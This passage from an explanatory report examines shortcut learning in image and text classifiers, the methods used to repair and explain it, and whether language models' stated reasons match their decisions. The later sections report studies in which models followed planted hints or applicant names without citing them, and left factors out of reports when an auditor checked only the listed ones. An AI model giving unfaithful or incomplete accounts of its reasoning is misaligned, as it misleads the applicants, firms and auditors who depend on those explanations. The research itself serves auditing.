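For example, CFKD might take an image of healthy tissue and shift its colours towards those of the other hospital's images until the model classifies it as cancer. The teacher labels the altered image as healthy, and the model then trains on an image for which the colour shortcut gives the wrong answer.

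The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the four data sets in which 98% of each class followed the shortcut and on a naturally imbalanced set of ovarian follicle images.

| Task (shortcut) | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
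| Blond hair (sex) | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Cancer (hospital colours) | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Growing follicle (size) | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, some greatly. CFKD had the best average-group accuracy in six of the nine comparisons that Delzer and Bender ran, and raised it from 51.1% to 94.5% for the squares. But a worst-group accuracy of 51% on smiling faces is still no better than chance. Some repairs lowered worst-group accuracy. Group DRO did so for smiling faces, and DFR did so for blond hair. CFKD lowered it from 42.1% to 36.2% on a version of the cancer data in which only one of the four groups was rare, while average-group accuracy stayed at 75.4%.

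Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions hard. Except for the follicles, each model had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group, and the validation set had two images per rare group. A rare group's validation accuracy could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which made it a poor guide to which version of a repaired model to keep. DFR also had to reuse images that the model had already been trained on, although its inventors recommend setting fresh ones aside. A firm with more data might get better results.

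For the figures in the table, every method except CFKD had the advantage of receiving the correct group for each image. A firm would usually have to label these groups by hand. When Delzer and Bender instead derived the groups from explanations of the model's decisions, they got no usable labels for four of the nine data sets. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC with labels derived this way reduced the average-group accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

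### How much work do generated counterexamples take?

CFKD needs a good teacher, but no group labels. In most experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), the teacher was another model trained on data without the shortcut. This makes the experiments easy to repeat, but a firm that had such a model could use that model instead. A human teacher also worked in a test on the squares with a weaker shortcut. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance, so the improvement came from the teacher's accurate answers and not just from the extra images.

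Human teaching takes time. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a data set of 1,000 images would require 4,000 judgments. The method also depends heavily on the software that alters the images. On the cancer data, Bender and colleagues raised the average-group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with their preferred software, but none of three alternatives improved it, and two made it worse.

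The gains were smaller for classifiers built on a large pretrained model of tissue images. Average-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.6% for one of these classifiers and from 70.6% to 75.2% for another. A firm that starts from a pretrained model, as many now do, should probably expect gains of this size rather than the jump to 94.5% on synthetic squares.

Delzer and Bender worked on both the 2025 and 2026 studies, so the later study does not independently confirm the earlier results. Both report an average-group accuracy of 83.9% for the follicle classifier after CFKD, but the 2025 study starts from 65.9% and the 2026 study from 72.5%, which reduces the improvement from 18 percentage points to about 11.

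### Repairing text classifiers

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had found to sort the training data into groups automatically. DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the online comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier study that used groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, but that loss may be worthwhile for a company that moderates comments, particularly if the worst group consists of harmless comments by or about a minority.

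The same repair did not help on the sentence pairs. The most effective method there trained the model alongside a simple one that sees only the shortcuts. It raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on test sentences designed to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap. Another technique, which erases the shortcut from the model's internal numbers, lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. A firm therefore has to try several repairs on its own data rather than choose one by reputation.

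A repair can also reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. Ravuru and Srivastava applied one method to the comments twice, first with shortcuts from simple word statistics and then with their own patterns. Among comments that mentioned any of the eight identity groups, their patterns made BERT more accurate on harmless ones but less accurate on toxic ones. A platform using that version would remove fewer harmless comments but leave more abuse online, and its managers would have to decide which mistake is worse.

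## Do explanation methods reliably expose irrelevant features?

The best-known success of an explanation method involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a public collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the older model (a model scores 100% if it ranks every horse picture above every other picture).

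Lapuschkin and colleagues then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature attribution method. LRP works backwards from the model's output through its layers, dividing the output until every pixel has a share. The shares appear as a heatmap over the picture. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the older model's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright mark. Researchers had used the collection for years, apparently without noticing the marks.

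Editing the pictures confirmed the finding. Removing the mark from a horse picture stopped the older model from recognising a horse but did not change the network's answer. Pasting the mark onto a picture of a sports car made the older model call the car a horse.

Later accounts have sometimes exaggerated the case. The classifier's precision was about 80%, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as identifying horses almost perfectly because of the mark. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no mark. Many of these unmarked pictures came from riding competitions, and the model also relied on the hurdles.

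Lapuschkin and colleagues missed another shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand. They found it when they had a program sort the heatmaps into groups of similar ones. The network needed square pictures, so software had filled in the edges of the others, and the network partly recognised aeroplanes by this filling, which was usually plain blue sky. Here too they tested this by changing the filling, and the network's output changed considerably.

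### Would the heatmap have highlighted the mark anyway?

A highlighted mark is good evidence of a shortcut only if the heatmap would look different for a model that doesn't use the mark. The horse study made a similar comparison, but its two classifiers were different kinds of model and needed different versions of LRP.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a stricter comparison. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it couldn't help distinguish cats from dogs. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks of the same design on each version, repeating the training with five random starting points and five ways of splitting the data.

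They measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that a model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5. The models trained with the class-tied watermark scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had learned the shortcut. The models trained with the unrelated watermark scored about 0.89 on all three versions.

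Clark and colleagues then put the watermark on every test picture and applied five attribution methods to each model. For each picture they calculated

relative importance = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of any pixel

A value of 1 means the method treated the watermark's pixels like the rest of the picture. The table gives the averages for cat pictures.

| Method | Watermark tied to class in training | Watermark unrelated to class | No watermark in training |
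|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, epsilon version | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three settings. On the same pictures without the watermark, the values for that area were between 0.99 and 1.24. A simple edge-detection filter with no access to any model gave the watermark a value of 1.79.

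Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in relative importance each factor accounted for (R²). Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been tied to the class or unrelated to it in training accounted for at most 3%.

Training mattered more when all three settings were compared, with an R² of 0.08 to 0.31, but this was because the watermark got the most weight in the models trained without watermarks. An engineer who looked for the brightest watermark in the explanations would have suspected the only models that could not have learned anything about it.

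### What the methods were responding to

Clark and colleagues favour salience as the explanation, meaning that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in the picture, such as bright areas and sharp edges. To test this, they reversed how the computer stored colours, so that high numbers meant dark instead of bright. The pictures looked the same, and the models trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it.

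The choice of reference is a likely reason, at least for Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by comparing a picture with a reference picture. In this experiment, every number in the reference was zero. Zero means black in ordinary colours, so a pale watermark is far from the reference and can receive a lot of importance. When the colours are reversed, zero means white and the watermark is close to the reference. A lender's choice of reference group can similarly change the stated reasons for a refusal.

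A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In one version, Clark and colleagues darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUROC of models trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in bright pictures than in dark ones, whatever the model had learned. Deconvolution did better because it gave brightness extra importance in altered pictures only when the model had learned to use brightness as a shortcut. But in the watermark experiment, it was no better than the others at distinguishing watermarks tied to the class from unrelated ones.

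Heatmaps may still reveal something about a model. Every method gave the class-tied watermark slightly more importance than the unrelated one. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against "dog", and that information might have helped to separate the settings. Some of the apparent false alarms may also reflect the model's behaviour accurately. Models trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.87 when half the pictures had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark probably disturbed their decisions. A heatmap that highlighted it would then be accurate, though it would mislead anyone looking for something the model had learned.

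The result with reversed colours is harder to dismiss, because how the computer stores the same picture should not affect whether a watermark looks important. However, the experiments covered only images and one common type of network, with the methods' default settings. The result does not apply directly to a lender's table of incomes and debts. If a model ignores a feature, replacing the feature's number never changes the score, so its exact Shapley value is zero however large or unusual that number is.

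Other methods have done better at tracking what a model learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links a decision to parts of both the training pictures and the test picture. When a patch was added to training pictures of dogs, the share of the most important pixels that lay inside the patch rose as the patch became more common.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for classifiers that take images and text. The method searches for edits that change the decision and compares the resulting pattern with the normal pattern for similar cases. It flagged every tested case in which the model had relied on a planted image marker, and 73.8% of those with a planted line of text, with no false alarms. The tests were small, with at most 15 cases per group, but comparing a case with normal ones directly addresses the problem that Clark and colleagues found.

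### When an unrelated feature deserves its weight

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can highlight a feature that has no link to the outcome. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor if it helps the model by cancelling out noise in another feature.

Suppose an employer gives applicants a timed typing task. Good typists need 40 seconds and poor typists need 50. Half the computers are slow and add 10 seconds, and the employer assigns computers at random. A model receives two features, the measured time and the computer's delay.

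| Applicant | Measured time | Delay | Measured time minus delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good typist, fast computer | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Good typist, slow computer | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Poor typist, fast computer | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Poor typist, slow computer | 60 | 10 | 50 |

If the four cases are equally common, the delay alone says nothing about the applicant, because half the people at slow computers are good typists and so are half the people at fast ones. The measured time alone allows a model to be right 75% of the time, since it has to guess whenever the time is 50 seconds. With both features, the model can subtract the delay and always be right:

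score = 45 − measured time + delay

It accepts anyone with a score above zero. The delay has as much weight as the measured time, and it deserves it.

The poor typist with the fast computer has a score of −5. Relative to the average applicant, who has a measured time of 50 and a delay of 5, this person's measured time contributes nothing and the delay contributes −5. An explanation method would therefore attribute the whole rejection to the delay, which would suggest that the applicant failed because the computer was too fast. The arithmetic is correct, but a reviewer could easily mistake the delay for a shortcut and remove it, which would reduce the model's accuracy to 75%.

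Suppressors also undermine a common way of testing whether explanations are faithful. Researchers remove or scramble the features that a method ranks highest and check how far accuracy falls. Scrambling the delays in this example lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a method that ranks the delay highly scores well. That score is fair if the test is meant to measure what the model uses, but it doesn't show that the method can find shortcuts.

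Clark and colleagues suggest the unrelated watermark may also have been a suppressor. It covered part of the picture, so a good model might have learned to subtract it. Those models performed equally well with and without watermarks, and "correcting" them could have made them worse.

A firm can check whether a feature is a suppressor or a shortcut by testing whether it predicts the outcome by itself. The copyright mark did, because it distinguished horse pictures from the others, but the delay does not. Clark and colleagues point out that combining such one-feature tests with the full model can tell the two apart, whereas an attribution method alone cannot. The check is less conclusive if a feature is both, for example if the slow computers were all in a branch that attracted poor typists.

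### Planted words in text

Firms that classify complaints or reviews need to know whether attribution methods work on words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) devised a test with a known right answer. They invented words that did not occur in the data, inserted them into extra training texts, and labelled those texts according to the inserted words.

Some of these shortcuts were single words, while others required a second invented word to be present or depended on the order of two words. On texts whose labels followed the shortcut, models trained on the altered data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right half the time, which is chance level. The invented words must therefore have determined the decisions of the models trained on altered data, and a good attribution method should have ranked those words at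 the top.

The table shows the share of top-ranked words in short film reviews that were planted. BERT is the language model from the earlier tests of shortcuts, and the LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. For text, LIME works by deleting random words.

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, two words | BERT, word order | LSTM, single word | LSTM, two words | LSTM, word order |
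|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM on the more complicated shortcuts, and gradient times input showed the reverse pattern. Settings mattered just as much. Integrated gradients compares the text with a reference made of placeholder symbols, and changing the placeholder cut its result for word order in BERT from 71% to 14%. A firm that used a popular method with an unsuitable setting could miss a shortcut made of two words, and nothing in the highlighted text would reveal the problem.

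These results are from 2021, and the ranking of methods may not hold for newer models. Whatever the ranking, a firm still needs to test a method on its own type of model. The tests were also easier than they could have been, because the shortcuts were words that a method could highlight, unlike a shortcut such as formal style.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used more natural shortcuts. They inserted one arbitrarily chosen actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. The model classified 77% of reviews correctly when they kept their original actors, but about 44% when they contained the actor associated with the opposite label.

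Eshuijs and colleagues then compared how much importance each method gave to a planted name and to a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients. A new method, which examines the internal parts of the model that push it towards a label, separated them by an even wider margin. Switching off those parts reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 percentage points to 6 and hardly affected how the model classified reviews with their original actors.

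This is encouraging for a firm that already suspects its classifier relies on names. But the comparison covered only the scores of names, so it does not show that someone reading whole reviews would have noticed them. In one ordinary review that ended with a rating of 4/10, the new method put the most weight on the "10", which is a real shortcut. LIME's top word was "vampire" and that of integrated gradients was "annoy". A reader who didn't know about the ratings would have had to choose between three different explanations.

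### Shortcuts nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanation methods can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a signal to the images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They confirmed that the models relied on the signal by adding it to other images and counting how many predictions switched to that class. For comparison, they trained models that ignored the signals.

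Four attribution methods mostly exposed a tag when it was visible in the test picture. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the hand X-rays. They were only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background, so the methods largely missed it.

The methods also produced false positives. When a model that ignored the tag received a tagged X-ray, its heatmap still scored 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to the ideal heatmap for a model that relied on the tag. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with watermarks.

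An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a tagged X-ray, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on clean X-rays. They concluded that the heatmaps would not have alerted the engineer. Their numbers are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the two kinds of model's heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they describe as weak. But the engineer would have no sound model to compare with, and couldn't know that the difference had anything to do with a tag.

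Researchers also tested a concept-based method. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to that concept. It found the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but it did not find the blur. It found the tag and the stripes only when the user supplied the right examples, since the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the problem.

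Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the defective models was 4 without explanations and 3 among people who saw explanations but had not been warned about shortcuts. The explanations made these people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only those using the concept method gave a median rating below the midpoint, at 2.

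*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this conclusion is. The paper claims in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a common measure for comparing very different kinds of explanation on this task. An automated search can also help, as it did with the blue edges in the aeroplane pictures, because a program can compare thousands of heatmaps, while a person tires after a few dozen.

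Some shortcuts may remain invisible even when a heatmap locates them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that reveal it. A heatmap might show where those features are, but a doctor looking there would not see what they were. The paper therefore proposes comparing heatmaps statistically instead of relying on visual inspection.

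### Confirming a suspicion

An attribution can show that a feature contributed to a score by one method's definition of importance, which is enough to justify a test. It does not establish that the model learned to connect the feature with the outcome, because the method may be responding to brightness, an unsuitable reference or a suppressor. A model may also use a shortcut that the explanation omits, because the shortcut is a blur or is missing from the cases somebody chose to inspect.

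The psychologist Oskar Pfungst faced a similar problem with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A commission of experts had watched Hans answer correctly. Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. This one change showed that the horse depended on cues from the questioner, which observers could not have learned from correct answers alone, however many they saw.

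Adebayo and colleagues' check on their own models is a convenient version of this test for classifiers:

shortcut score = cases that switch to the suspected class when the feature is added / cases tested

The tested cases must lack the feature and must not already be in the suspected class. Suppose a heatmap suggests that the bank's complaints model relies on capitals to label complaints urgent. The bank takes 200 complaints that the model labels "not urgent" and retypes them in capitals. If 170 become urgent, the score is 0.85. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a signal when its score was above about that level. If ten become urgent, the score is 0.05 and the heatmap was probably a false alarm, at least for capitals on their own.

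The bank also needs a comparison, because a model can react to any unfamiliar change. It could retype the same complaints with double spaces between the words, which shouldn't affect the model's decisions. If that also changed 150 complaints to urgent, the model would be unstable, but the bank would have little evidence of a specific link between capitals and urgency. The bank could also remove capitals from complaints that have them, a check like the one on the horse pictures. These invariance tests measure the model's decisions directly, so their results don't depend on how an attribution method defines importance.

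A firm that plans to use an attribution method regularly should test the method too. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which researchers add a coloured block to 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training pictures, and train a separate model at each step. As the models come to depend on the block, a sound method should give less importance to the real content of the pictures. If the method's scores stay the same while the models' behaviour changes, the firm cannot rely on it to expose irrelevant features.

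All these checks require running the model on altered cases. An explanation supplied by the firm under audit may mislead, so an outside auditor needs access to the model itself.

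## Can a language model explain its own classifications?

A company can now set up a classifier by describing the categories to a large language model, pasting in a complaint, a CV or a loan application, and asking for a label. It can ask for a reason in the same request. For example, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) gave three language models 21 facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and asked for the probability of repayment and a brief explanation.

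A language model's explanation of its own decision is easy to put straight into a letter or a file because it is in plain English, it refers to the applicant's own details, and the model can rewrite it for a loan officer or an auditor. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) proposes using language models in mortgage approval to write short accounts for different audiences, instead of relying only on feature scores. But language models write fluently whether or not the facts support what they write, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an ungrounded reason for a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one.

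### The reason is a second output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from the text so far. If the prompt asks for the label first, the model has already written "refuse" when it starts on the reason, so it writes a reason that fits both the refusal and the application. Nothing in this process ensures that this reason identifies the details that produced the label.

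People often prompt a model to write its reasoning before the label, a method researchers call chain of thought. The reasoning can then affect the label, because the model processes it before answering. But the model also processes the whole application, so an applicant's name can influence the label without appearing in the reasoning.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can't look up the true reason for a model's answer, so they often plant one. The usual test has four steps:

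1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these cases have written reasoning that cites the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models often followed the pattern but never mentioned it, and they wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers it led them to.

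In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for telltale words such as "professor". The table gives the results for five of the models.

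| Model | Reasoning relies openly on the hint (judge) | Telltale words in the reasoning | Telltale words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most for a business, because a firm would normally put the final answer in a customer's file and discard the reasoning. The two models whose reasoning mentioned the hint most often almost never mentioned it in their answers. Some of these omissions may be due to brevity, since the prompt asked the models only to select one answer, not to justify it.

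A model's percentage can vary from study to study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a different standard for what counts as citing them, and possible updates to the model. The standard alone can make a large difference. For the professor hint, the judge found open reliance in 53.9% of cases, while a second method that also accepted keyword matches put the figure at 97.3%. Keyword matching can count cases where a model mentions the professor but presents its answer as the result of independent reasoning.

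Open reliance also depended on the kind of hint. The judge found it in 79.4% of cases when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The second kind is closer to ordinary business, where a file may well contain an earlier decision or a colleague's opinion.

### Do the explanations help to predict the model?

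In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that planted cues test a weakness that is disappearing as models improve. The newest models do follow wrong hints less often, but they still sometimes follow them. Mayne and colleagues propose testing instead whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do in similar cases.

They used real records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A second model, the predictor, saw one record, the first model's answer, and another record that differed in one or two features. It guessed the first model's answer to the new record, once without the explanation and once with it. They then calculated

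share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations remove 30% of its errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide.

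However, much of that information is also available from outside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family (such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3) that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the replacements removed 28.0% of errors, compared with 30.2% for the models' own explanations. The advantage of own explanations was statistically significant and ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across model families. A model's explanations therefore do seem to contain some information specific to that model, but another model's explanations provided most of the benefit.

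Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so the men died both times. This failure was not typical, and on the income data, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in race or sex.

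### The hiring study

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning would reveal race or sex as a factor in its hiring decisions. They varied the names on 111 real CVs from information technology to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

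With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gaps between groups close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include: the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CVs. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, though the gaps between the sexes were generally smaller.

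The gaps remained at a similar size after Karvonen and Marks removed the praise of diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that this language does not explain the direction of the gaps.

In those tests the three commercial models answered only yes or no. When they had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet here, because the newer model rejected nearly everybody.) Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for words about race and sex and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of either as a factor.

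They also tested a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They read its reasoning for the 63 CVs where changing the name changed the decision. Again, none of it mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter who checked only the reasoning would have seen ordinary remarks about skills and experience in every case.

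The study covers only two racial groups and two sexes, and its prompts typically lacked the detailed job description a real employer would include. The models are more than a year old, so the size of the effect may differ today. But the result about the reasoning needs only one comparison of the same CV under two names, which any employer can repeat on the model it uses now.

Checking the reasons against the CV would not have caught the problem. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, treats the accuracy of a stated assessment as a compliance matter. It tests whether the assessment is consistent with the CV and makes no claim about the computation that produced it. A model can correctly state that a candidate has five years of Java experience and still omit the factor that decided the outcome.

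### Changing the input

The most widely available alternative is to ignore the model's stated reason, change the application and see whether the label changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as religion or writing style. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and sends both to the model under test. A factor counts as hidden if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount but the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

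They tried this on seven models with 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed by a single sentence about religion. The model refused one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Two Gemma models favoured applications written in formal language by 3.3 and 4.4 points. A lender would probably not have thought to test for this preference, and a search for mentions of race or sex would have missed it.

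The method found 85% of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues hid in a model. It can't find a factor that neither a person nor a machine has suggested. Rewriting an application to test one factor may also change others, and a separate quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors for this reason.

A tester should also change factors that the model does not name, because the model may leave some out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five language models that were told how an auditor would score their reports. The models left factors out when the auditor checked only the factors they listed, but reported truthfully when the choice of checks did not depend on the list.

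One can also ask the model what would have changed its decision, then test the claim. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the test must take place in a new conversation, because the original answer could otherwise influence the second.

Explaining every decision this way takes a lot of computation. AlMarri and colleagues estimated Shapley values for their language models by running each altered loan record through the model. With 21 features, four random orders and five reference records, one explanation takes about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls, so a lender would need 4.4 million calls to explain 10,000 refusals. Gemma 2's answer to a general question about the ratio of debt to income was that a high ratio makes repayment less likely, but its Shapley values suggest that high ratios raised its estimates of repayment. Those values are rough and the models were small,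 but a lender could not safely have given Gemma's answer as a reason for refusing a loan.

### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the effect of race and sex from inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about two groups and took the difference, which gives a direction u that roughly represents race or sex. While the model read a CV, they changed each list of activations v to

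v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far v points in that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every candidate is at the midpoint. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1 point. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The same edit also reduced a gap that appeared when CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college. This is strong evidence that the models used race, since the edit was derived from a separate set of texts. But the edit corrects for a factor that somebody already suspects, and it does not produce a list of reasons for a letter. General tools for reading activations have been less useful. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the model's inputs, and found that interpretability tools gave no improvement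 on Qwen3-8B.

### Letting another model decide

A firm can avoid the problem by using the language model only to prepare the inputs. In Buckmann and Hill's classifier, the language model turns the text into numbers, and a logistic regression uses them to make the decision. But the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so the firm still has to delete words or phrases to learn what the classifier responds to.

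For loans, the language model could instead extract named facts from documents, such as monthly rent and length of employment, and the lender could use a scorecard to decide. The reasons would then come from the scorecard, and an employee could check each fact against the document. The language model could still cause harm by misreading a payslip or interpreting some people's documents more favorably than others'.

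Some firms instead use a language model to explain a decision that something else made. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a system that flags suspicious Bitcoin transactions. A language model wrote a justification for each case, citing regulations. The researchers used Shapley values to divide the credit for the flags among the system's parts, and a fixed rule based on a wallet's risk score received about 94%. The justifications read as though the language model had weighed the evidence, and some cited regulations that did not apply.

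Even a correct description of a simple rule can be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails on two grounds, because its assets exceed the limit and it already owns a suitable home. A language model given the rules mentioned only the assets. Twenty models explained refusals that had several grounds. In 37% of the explanations that gave one ground completely and correctly, a person who fixed everything cited would still have been refused. The remedy is to compute the list of reasons from the rules and use the language model only to phrase it.

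### What a customer of a closed model can do

The options for explaining a language model's classifications differ in the access they require. Many firms use a model through a supplier's website or programming interface and never see its weights.

| Approach | Access needed | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the written reason | The output | Yes, though the supplier may show only a summary of the reasoning |
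| Change the input and compare labels | Permission to send many requests | Yes |
| Examine or edit activations | The weights | No, unless the supplier does it |
| Feed the model's numbers to a simple classifier | The numbers for each text | Only if the supplier provides them |
| Extract named facts for a scorecard | The output | Yes |

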